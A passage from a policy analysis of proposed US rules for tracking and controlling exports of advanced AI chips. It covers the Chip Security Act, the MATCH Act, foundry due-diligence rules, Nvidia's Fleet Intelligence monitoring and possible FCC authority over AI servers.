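Re-exports matter because TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan. A chip can go from there to a server factory in another country and then to its buyer without entering the United States. The Act would apply to that chip only if US export law covers it, which depends on separate rules about foreign-made chips.

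A company can also export a chip without selling it. Google would do so if it shipped its own TPUs from the United States to a data centre it owns in Europe.

The Act would put most of the responsibility on exporters and chip designers. The latest public version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), exempts foundries from the safeguard requirement unless they also designed the chip. But the Commerce Department could demand information from anyone involved in making, selling, distributing or guarding an exported chip. Violations would carry the penalties in the 2018 law, which include civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, so an exporter that illegally shipped $50 million of servers could be fined up to $100 million.

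### Which chips the Act would cover

The Commerce Department keeps a list of products that are subject to export controls, and each entry has a classification number. The Act uses several of these entries to define the chips it covers. The main one is 3A090, which includes advanced AI chips and measures them by total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation**

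Under thresholds the Commerce Department set in October 2023, 3A090 covers data centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The rule also covers some smaller chips, because a vendor could otherwise split one powerful chip into several weaker ones. It covers a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres scores 6.67, so it would be covered. A second tier includes some chips that are less powerful for their size.

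Published peak speeds give these approximate results:

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood TPU | 4,614 (8-bit) | 36,900 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 (16-bit) | 20,900 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 (16-bit) | 15,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 (16-bit) | 12,500 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 (16-bit) | 10,700 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 (16-bit) | 2,370 |

All of these except the H20 are well above 4,800. The definition depends on performance, so it doesn't favour one vendor's design over another's. Huawei's chip also meets the technical test, but Huawei shipments would need a safeguard only if US export law covered them.

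The H20 performs just below the limits for the second tier, but the US government still restricted it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia and AMD directly that they needed licences to export certain chips to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The 2026 amendment adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" to the listed categories, which might cover chips designed to fall just below a threshold.

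The other entries stop vendors from avoiding the rule by packaging or classifying a chip differently. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain a 3A090 chip, so a Dell server with H100s would need a safeguard too. Entries ending in ".z" cover products that meet the AI chip limits but belong mainly to another category, such as 5A002.z for products that use encryption. The 2026 amendment excludes products that vendors don't design or market for data centres, which would leave out gaming cards, even those powerful enough for 3A090.

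### How the requirement changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. It would have required chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of enactment.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), this version allowed a year and accepted periodic on-site audits as one of about four options. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

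| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion |
| Ways to comply | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures that verify location | Audits, attestations, timed signals or other methods the Commerce Department accepts |
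| Stronger measures later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Available if the rule harms US competitiveness and meets other tests |

The 2025 bill would have required the same function in every exported chip, though not necessarily the same circuit, because vendors could have used software. The 2026 versions specify only a result, requiring the exporter to have a safeguard that shows whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". Those destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others that the Commerce Department names.

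Three exporters could meet the requirement in different ways:

- Google sends TPUs to its own data centre in Europe. As a US company that keeps control of the chips, it periodically attests that none are missing.
- AMD sells chips to a foreign research institute, and inspectors visit to count them.
- Nvidia sells chips to a foreign cloud company, which runs software that checks their location.

In this example, only Nvidia's chips would need a way to report their location. The Commerce Department could also set different requirements by region and company, so two identical chips might have different safeguards.

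Inspection costs would push some exporters towards software. If an inspection costs $20,000 and the department wants two a year, the annual cost would be $4 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips and $400 per chip at a site with 100. Operators of large sites might be content with inspections, but those with small sites would have a strong reason to prefer an automatic check.

The first stage of the Act is unlikely to require new circuits. Both the 2025 bill and the 2026 amendment limit that stage to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. The amendment also specifies that it does not direct the Commerce Department to mandate location verification requiring physical hardware changes. The department could still consider stronger measures later. It would have two years to finish its first assessment and up to two more to impose any measures it chose. If the Act became law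 in December 2026, those measures might not apply until December 2030.

Unlike the USB-C mandate, this approach would let vendors adopt better methods without waiting for a new law. But an audit adds nothing to the chip that a government could build on later, so a rule that accepts audits would do little to get usage reporting or licences into every AI chip.

### Would chip tracking work?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

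Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the House bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account on 12 November. He said that in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the proposed safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. He has an interest in making the bill look practical, so his account alone would be fairly weak evidence.

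The basic method for checking a chip's location is simple. A server at a known place times the chip's reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip smuggled to Shanghai would take at least 38 milliseconds. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the server.

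The check is less informative when a reply is slow, because a congested network can delay the reply from a chip that is where it should be. The check also depends on a secret key that identifies the chip. If a smuggler could copy the key to a computer in Singapore, that computer could answer for the missing chip. The industry's argument that location checks are untested against determined smugglers is stronger than its argument that nobody can build them. Neither is a strong objection to audits, which the 2026 versions also accept and which don't need new technology.

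Rehman argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because a company that expects a visit can prepare for it. A company that had sold its chips to a smuggler could borrow others before the inspectors arrived. Checking serial numbers or verifying each chip's identity cryptographically would make this harder.

### Could tracking make chips less secure?

In August 2025, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia's best-known objection is that such features would give hackers a way in and introduce other vulnerabilities.

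This was a reasonable response to the original bill. The bill's first stage required only location verification, but it also told the Commerce Department to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have led to a kill switch.

The June 2026 amendment dropped that part of the study. It specifies that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, a kill switch, or anything else that hinders a chip's operation or meaningfully undermines its security. When the department considers stronger measures, it must examine whether they would create new vulnerabilities. These provisions answer much of Nvidia's objection, but they don't remove the department's powers under other laws.

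Location checks still carry some risk because they add software that may have flaws. The amendment would also let the department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which foreign spies would probably like to see. But the possible damage is smaller than with a kill switch, which a hacker could use to shut down a data centre. Breaking a location check could make it easier to hide a theft or cause a false alarm.

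Supporters also argue that the checks could help foreign buyers. The 2025 bill suggests that better detection of smuggling would allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The 2026 amendment calls for the Commerce Department to recommend such changes but doesn't guarantee them.

### The defence bill and the AI OVERWATCH Act

In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was still not law. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

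The House version of the defence bill is H.R. 8800 (House Armed Services Committee, *FY27 NDAA Resources*). Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Leaders of the two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

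Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval the measures needed to go into the compromise defense bill. Congressional leaders had not yet released the text, so its wording could differ from the June amendment. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill before it went to the president.

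The package would include two other bills. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Jim Banks had already got into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), concerns where AI chips may go. Faisal describes three main provisions:

- Vendors could not sell chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
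- Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Act would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

The US government currently considers exports of some older chips to China case by case. These chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Introl's *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers*.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply to AMD as well as Nvidia, but it limits who may buy a chip and doesn't require the chip to have any particular feature. A vendor could comply by refusing to sell to Chinese customers and selling the same chip to everyone else. The Chip Security Act would help the government find out whether those chips stayed with their buyers.

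### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, before the final text was issued, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips. Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent out computing power. The announced requirement did not cover every cloud customer abroad, or other foreign buyers such as universities.

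Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a tool for data centre operators. By May 2026 it was free to customers with Hopper, Blackwell or Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's three most recent generations, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It monitors the chips' health and can use cryptography to verify that they are genuine. It assesses their location from server data and message travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results to show the chips' identity and location in US government audits.

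The software covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia made its announcement. That is a small share of the total, since Nvidia shipped several times as many to China alone in the first half of 2026.

Nvidia can impose this condition because neoclouds need its chips and demand exceeds supply. It already requires them to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Tom's Hardware also reported, in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. This resembles Microsoft's certification of Windows PCs, except that Nvidia's condition applies to the companies that buy its hardware.

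At least one affected company, International Computer Concepts, seems willing to comply. It is an American company that sells Nvidia systems and has a base in Malaysia. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the company, as saying that if promising to use the software helped customers get approval for chips, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". He was more worried that new US export rules would delay sales to honest buyers.

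Nvidia's requirement can't bind AMD, Google or Huawei, because it is a term of doing business with Nvidia. A neocloud that dislikes it can buy from another vendor, if that vendor has chips to sell. Nvidia can also change the requirement or make exceptions without outside approval.

A law would reduce this disadvantage by imposing a similar duty on Nvidia's American competitors. This may be part of why Nvidia has become more open to legislation, though it was also under pressure from Congress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

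### Chips that stay in the United States

The June amendment excludes chips in the United States, including many that American cloud companies and AI developers use. An AI developer could train a model there using only chips that don't report their location or usage.

The exclusion also makes the Act less effective against smuggling. A buyer in California could order servers, claim they are for domestic use and then secretly ship them to China. The Act wouldn't require anyone to add a safeguard before the buyer received the servers, and the buyer wouldn't add one before smuggling them.

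Vendors could close part of this gap voluntarily. If they used software for location checks, installing it on every chip might be cheaper than keeping separate versions for home and abroad. But audits and attestations would not spread this way, because they aren't part of the product.

### Chips already abroad

A foreign data centre that received its chips before the rule took effect could keep using them without a safeguard unless they moved to another country or got a new user or use. Older chips would matter less as owners replaced them, but a company that wanted to avoid tracking could keep them for several years.

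Renting out computing time is harder to regulate, because the customer can be in China while the chip stays in Malaysia with the same owner. The Commerce Department tried to address this with a remote-access rule in November 2026. According to Faisal's article on customer lists, foreign data centres need a US licence if they supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. If these points are TPP, the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

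The remote-access rule controls who uses chips that left the United States long ago, but it doesn't add a feature to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time.

Nvidia has said it will follow the rule worldwide, but it wants Congress to authorise the rule. That would give the rule the clear authority that the FCC's broadcast flag lacked. The Commerce Department already has broad powers over exports, but a company could still argue that renting out a computer isn't an export.

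### Chips from vendors outside US control

The largest gap in a worldwide rule is in China, where Huawei's shipments are now not far behind Nvidia's. When a Chinese company designs a chip, has it made in China and sells it to a Chinese customer, no shipment crosses a border. The US government could claim authority over some of these chips because they are made with American technology, but it would have little practical way to add a safeguard to them.

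Allowing more American chips into China may not change the country's push to develop its own AI hardware and software. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the decision to sell H200s there did not appear to be doing so. A ban on Blackwell sales to China wouldn't put a safeguard in Huawei's chips, and it would leave Huawei with less competition at home.

Smaller vendors such as FuriosaAI in South Korea and Axelera AI in the Netherlands don't need to ship anything from the United States, so whether the Act bound them would depend on how far US law extends to chips made elsewhere.

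Foreign competition could weaken the rule for American vendors. The June amendment requires the Commerce Department to compare US and foreign chips every year. The department could waive the safeguards if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not addressed the problem of foreign chips the rule doesn't cover. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

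These tests are hard to meet, and the department might never use the waiver. But if Huawei began selling large numbers of untracked chips in Southeast Asia or the Middle East, Nvidia and AMD would have a strong reason to ask for it.

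## Could chip factories and their suppliers bind AI chip designers?

TSMC manufactures AI processors for competing companies, including Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It also makes them for FuriosaAI in South Korea, which doesn't need to ship anything from the United States. A condition on what TSMC may manufacture could therefore bind vendors that a US export rule would miss. The condition would not bind Huawei, which relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC.

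### A few suppliers serve almost everyone

TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Its share of all foundry revenue, which includes simpler chips, was 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

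Few companies make leading-edge chips because a factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to learn to run well. It also needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML.

| What AI chips need | Main suppliers | Vendors that depend on them |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge manufacturing | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Cerebras, FuriosaAI |
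| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (50%), Samsung (33%), Micron (18%) | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, FuriosaAI |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE and Amkor taking some of the overflow | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | All of the above, through their foundries |

The memory shares are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A condition on memory would miss a few designs, such as Cerebras's, which puts its memory on the processor itself.

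The four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main advanced packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a processor's circuits. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones and PCs. A rule for foundries would therefore need a threshold to separate AI chips from the rest, while a rule for high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging would affect mostly AI chips even without one.

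TSMC could turn a designer away because other customers are waiting. TrendForce reports that customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity on two of its most advanced process generations. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* calls the company a "kingmaker" among customers competing for one of those generations. China, by contrast, had no good substitute for Broadcom's and Intel's chips when the two companies resisted its wireless standard. However, TSMC would find it much harder to resist if Nvidia and its other large customers objected together.

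Samsung would have to follow the same rule, because a vendor that strongly disliked the required feature might switch foundries for its next chip, even though moving a design takes a lot of engineering work. Samsung has a $16.5 billion agreement with Tesla and orders for an Nvidia accelerator, the Groq 3, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

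The US foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, including some chips. It helps determine which TSMC-made chips the Chip Security Act would cover.

Suppose a South Korean company hires TSMC to make an AI chip in Taiwan and wants to sell it to a data centre in China. The rule applies in four steps:

1. **The product.** The chip must belong to a category that the rule covers. For advanced AI chips this is mainly 3A090, the entry based on processing performance.
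2. **The technology.** The chip must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a factory that is, or has a "major component" that is, such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export control office, counts any equipment involved in any stage of production, including testing. One inspection machine could be enough.
3. **The destination.** The chip must be going to a country, or in some cases a company, that the rule names. China is one of these countries.
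4. **The licence.** If the chip passes all three tests, US export law applies to it even though it has never been in the United States. The seller needs a licence, which the US government can refuse or grant with conditions.

The technology test excludes very few leading AI chips, because nearly every advanced factory uses American equipment. The destination test is a bigger limit. In 2022 the licence requirement for these chips covered China, and in 2023 the Commerce Department expanded it to a longer list of countries. In January 2025 the department's AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement worldwide, but the department later informally rescinded the rule, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026).

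Even a worldwide export rule would not cover chips sold to American buyers. Shipping a chip from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Texas is not a re-export, and neither is selling a Texas company a chip that TSMC made in Arizona. To cover those chips, a government would have to regulate their manufacture.

### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

US export rules had effectively barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

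Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, citing government officials, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million processors, before allowing for defects.

TSMC knew the size of the dies, the process it used to make them and the name of the company that ordered them, but it lacked reliable information about where they would go next. An outside laboratory exposed the problem by opening a finished product. A foundry may therefore be easy to deceive about its buyer even if it can measure a die very precisely.

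### The foundry due-diligence rule

Before 2025, the Commerce Department's guidance told foundries to be suspicious of an order if the finished product would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Some chips fell below the transistor limit but were still powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also avoid suspicion by ordering dies just under the limit and having another company combine them in one package.

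The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) replaced this guidance with a presumption. If a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, the law presumes that it is a restricted data centre chip. The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

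- The chip's designer is approved or authorized.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo such as China, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on an approved list attests to the same thing.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, probably to allow for ordinary processors becoming more complex.

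The foundry calculates the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process can fit 130 million, a 200-square-millimetre die counts as 26 billion transistors, which is under the limit, but a package with two such dies counts as 52 billion. A designer can't lower the figure by claiming to have left part of the die empty.

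The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Broadcom and Cerebras. The list of packaging companies had 24, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE and Amkor. Smaller vendors such as FuriosaAI and Axelera AI were not on the first list of designers, but they could qualify as authorized designers, a category for companies with headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries and no parent company in China. An authorized designer must give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry sends to the US government every quarter.

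The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order even if nobody had discovered the link to Huawei. Sophgo is headquartered in China, so it couldn't have become an approved or authorized designer, and TSMC or an approved packaging company would have had to package the chips and count the transistors. A front company in Taiwan or Japan with a hidden Chinese owner would be harder to catch. Foundries must use a questionnaire to check that authorized designers are legitimate, but a well-prepared front company might answer it convincingly.

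The rule was still in force in 2026. The department had planned to tighten the conditions for authorized designers in April, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer can be authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. The rule's reach is less clear, because its text covers exports to any country but relies on a licensing provision that came from the AI Diffusion Rule.

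### A certificate for every large chip design

The foundry rule is based on who designed a chip and how large the chip is. It does not require the chip to have any particular feature, but a government could use much the same system to require one.

Suppose Taiwan, South Korea and the United States agreed on a new condition. No foundry in the three countries could manufacture dies for a data centre chip with more than 30 billion transistors unless an accredited body had certified that its design contained a circuit for reporting the chip's location. The FCC already relies on private certification bodies to approve radio devices. For chips, the procedure might work like this:

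1. The designer gives the certification body its source design, its firmware and the layout file, which describes the shapes on every layer of the chip.
2. The body checks that the circuit is in the source design and that the layout matches. It then computes a hash of the layout file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and puts the hash on the certificate.
3. The designer sends the layout to the foundry, which computes the hash again. If the two codes differ, the foundry may not make the masks, the stencils that it uses to print the circuits.
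4. The body tests some of the first finished chips, and later takes samples from normal production.
5. Packaging plants and memory makers ask for the certificate before they package the dies or supply memory for them.

The last step is similar to the DVD licence's limits on who could buy decryption chips. It would also make it harder for a designer to split a large chip into several small dies, because the packaging plant would see them together.

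A rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in January already requires third-party testing in the United States before certain AI chips can be exported to China. But those tests verify a chip's performance, which is easier than showing that nobody can switch off its location check.

Certification would also take time. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship. If an eight-week review began only when the design was complete, the wait from final design to shipment would grow by about half. The body could shorten the delay by starting its review before the design was finished. Small corrections would need a faster procedure, like the FCC's permissive changes, because even a trivial correction would change the hash.

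### What a foundry can see in a design file

A foundry can confirm that a layout file matches its certificate. It can also measure the die, estimate the number of transistors and count the wafers it has made. It already runs software that checks layouts for problems such as two wires being too close together to print reliably.

A foundry would find it much harder to tell what the circuits do. The layout shows tens of billions of transistors as shapes, without the source design that explains their purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security found it challenging to assess even a chip's performance from a design file, and understood that some contracts could prevent foundries from analysing the file at all. Its 2025 rule therefore relies on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. In this hypothetical system, the foundry would have to trust the certification body on whether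 the feature worked.

Governments could make the foundry's job easier by requiring every designer to use the same layout for the location circuit, so that the foundry's software could search the file for that pattern. But a match would prove only that the circuit was there, and the designer might have left it unconnected or might later install firmware that ignored it. A standard layout would also need a new version for each manufacturing process, and it could hold back better designs, as Apple said of USB-C.

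Foundries also change the layouts they receive, inserting detailed versions of standard parts and adjusting shapes so they print correctly. The certificate would therefore have to cover the file as the designer delivered it, and inspectors would need the foundry's records of its changes.

### Who would be the liable party?

The foundry is the easiest company to punish, since it can't move a factory to avoid a fine. But if the law held foundries responsible for hidden flaws that they couldn't find, they might refuse to work with small or unfamiliar designers. It would make more sense to hold each company responsible for what it controls:

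- The foundry would be liable if it manufactured a chip without a valid certificate, or from a file that didn't match.
- The designer would be liable if it misled the certification body or later disabled the feature through firmware.
- The certification body would lose its accreditation, and might pay a fine, if it skipped the required tests.

A front company could close after breaking the rules. The foundry could protect itself by asking new designers for a deposit, like the bond that registered car importers post in the United States.

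The condition would also need an end date for old designs. Otherwise a vendor could keep ordering an uncertified chip for years, as pistol makers kept selling older models in California.

### How many chips would Chinese foundries make outside the rule?

IDC's figures for the Chinese market give Huawei's shipments directly, and the market shares imply rough totals for the next four Chinese designers:

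| Designer | Share of the Chinese market | Approximate shipments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | 60,000 |

That makes about 950,000 chips. If the second half of the year only matched the first, the five companies would ship about 1.9 million in 2026, including 1.1 million from Huawei.

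These figures are for shipments, so they may overstate what Chinese factories can make. Some of Huawei's processors could contain the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, and other designers may have used foreign foundries or old stock. SMIC's revenue rose 20 percent in the second quarter, but TrendForce attributes this partly to orders for consumer electronics and the supporting chips around AI processors. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how many AI processors SMIC can produce.

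Memory could also limit Chinese production. The three high-bandwidth memory makers in Counterpoint's figures are South Korean or American. However, the Chinese memory maker CXMT increased its share of the wider memory market from 4 to 10 percent in a year, and Huawei announced in 2025 that it would use its own high-bandwidth memory.

Even where US law technically covers SMIC's chips, the US has little leverage over the company. TSMC has a strong interest in obeying US rules, whereas SMIC already faces US restrictions and answers to a government that opposes them. A certification rule could bind Chinese foundries only if China adopted it too.

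### What the MATCH Act would change

Makers of chipmaking equipment know even less about chip designs than foundries do. A lithography machine prints whatever pattern is on the mask, so ASML couldn't check for a location circuit. But equipment makers can influence which factories are able to produce advanced chips.

The MATCH Act, one of the bills that supporters wanted to add to the US defence bill, would use this power against Chinese factories. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the version introduced in April, has three main parts:

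- **Equipment.** The US government would deny licences to send certain tools anywhere in China. They include every immersion lithography machine, the type that Chinese foundries use for their most advanced chips because they can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines. Existing factories in China with foreign owners would be exempt.
- **Factories.** Facilities linked to Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and some other companies would lose access to a much wider range of goods, and to repairs, software updates and technical advice for equipment they already have.
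- **Allies.** Other countries that make the equipment would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they didn't, the United States would extend its own controls to their companies' products, even if the products contained only a tiny amount of controlled American content.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports in *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* that an amendment removed a blanket ban on one type of etching tool.

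The Commerce Department can loosen today's controls on its own, but it couldn't waive a law. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* suggests the bill would make US policy "almost immutable", which is probably too strong because the April version would expire after five years.

In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the bill, argues that China uses front companies to evade bans on individual companies, and that weaker controls in allied countries put American equipment makers at a disadvantage. A rule covering all of China would make front companies less useful.

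Much of the cost would fall on allies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon among the bill's primary targets. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales could be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The United States would need Dutch cooperation for any foundry rule that depended on ASML, so a fight over this bill could make a later agreement harder.

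On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might leave the bill until 2027.

### Do tighter controls speed up Chinese production?

Critics argue that export controls push China to build what it can no longer buy. A Chinese factory that can still get ASML's machines has little reason to try a less reliable domestic one. If it loses access, domestic toolmakers gain a customer and, just as importantly, a place to test and improve their machines. Huawei is a partial precedent, since it developed its own operating system after losing access to Google's apps.

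Supporters reply that China was already trying to become self-sufficient, and that motivation isn't enough to build a lithography machine. They also expect a servicing ban to have an effect fairly soon. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them, and that Huawei's existing equipment could become obsolete within a few years without it.

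CXMT's growth shows that a Chinese company can expand quickly under the present controls, but it doesn't settle the argument, because it happened during a boom in which the memory market grew by 385 percent in a year. Both sides could be right, since a ban might reduce China's output of AI chips for several years but eventually leave it with a stronger equipment industry.

A total ban would also take away an incentive for Chinese foundries to comply with a hardware mandate. While these foundries still need foreign machines and repairs, other governments could offer licences for them to any foundry that accepted design certification and inspections. The MATCH Act would require the US government to deny those licences, so it could not offer them in exchange for compliance. China might well refuse such an offer anyway, given its restrictions on foreign security chips.

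## Could importing countries and large buyers bind AI chip vendors?

An importing country can set a condition on every AI chip sold or used within its borders, whoever designed it. Such a rule could cover chips that the Chip Security Act misses, including chips that never leave the United States and chips from foreign vendors that export nothing from it. Large buyers could put similar conditions in their contracts.

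A vendor can ignore a small market more easily than a large one. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). (GPUs are the type of AI chip that Nvidia and AMD sell.) That leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else, including the European Union. These shares are approximate because they come from a sample of known machines in 2025.

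### Do AI servers need FCC authorization?

AI servers need FCC equipment authorization because the FCC's definition of a digital device covers any modern computer. A server without a radio transmitter can use the easier route, the supplier's declaration of conformity.

Whether an AI accelerator needs its own FCC authorization depends on how the vendor sells it. An accelerator sold as an add-in card needs one, because FCC rules treat a plug-in board that speeds up a computer as a peripheral, and peripherals need their own authorization. A bare processor generally doesn't, and neither does a module that reaches the market only inside a finished server. In those cases the server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, is responsible to the FCC for the whole machine, and the rule would affect chip vendors through their customers.

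The Communications Act bans using non-compliant devices as well as selling them, so the FCC could also act against servers that Google builds around its TPUs for its own data centres, which a rule on sales alone might not cover.

The FCC's ban on listed companies' components also applies to products under a supplier's declaration. But it might not block every server with a Huawei processor, because the ban on Huawei covers only telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. The FCC also describes the component rule as limited to "communications equipment requiring FCC authorization". A server that routes internet traffic probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether one used only to train AI models does.

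### Could the FCC require a feature?

The FCC can exclude products quickly. According to Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) in *Tip of the Spear*, it usually updates the Covered List, its list of banned communications equipment, by the next business day after a qualifying security body finds an unacceptable risk. They think data centre hardware "could theoretically" be added next.

The US has already come close to restricting market access for one data centre component, Chinese-made optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over fibre. Li (2026) reported in *US weighs Chinese optical transceiver ban* that in August the FCC was considering a ban on new Chinese-made models. Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* that the products had avoided the curbs by mid-September.

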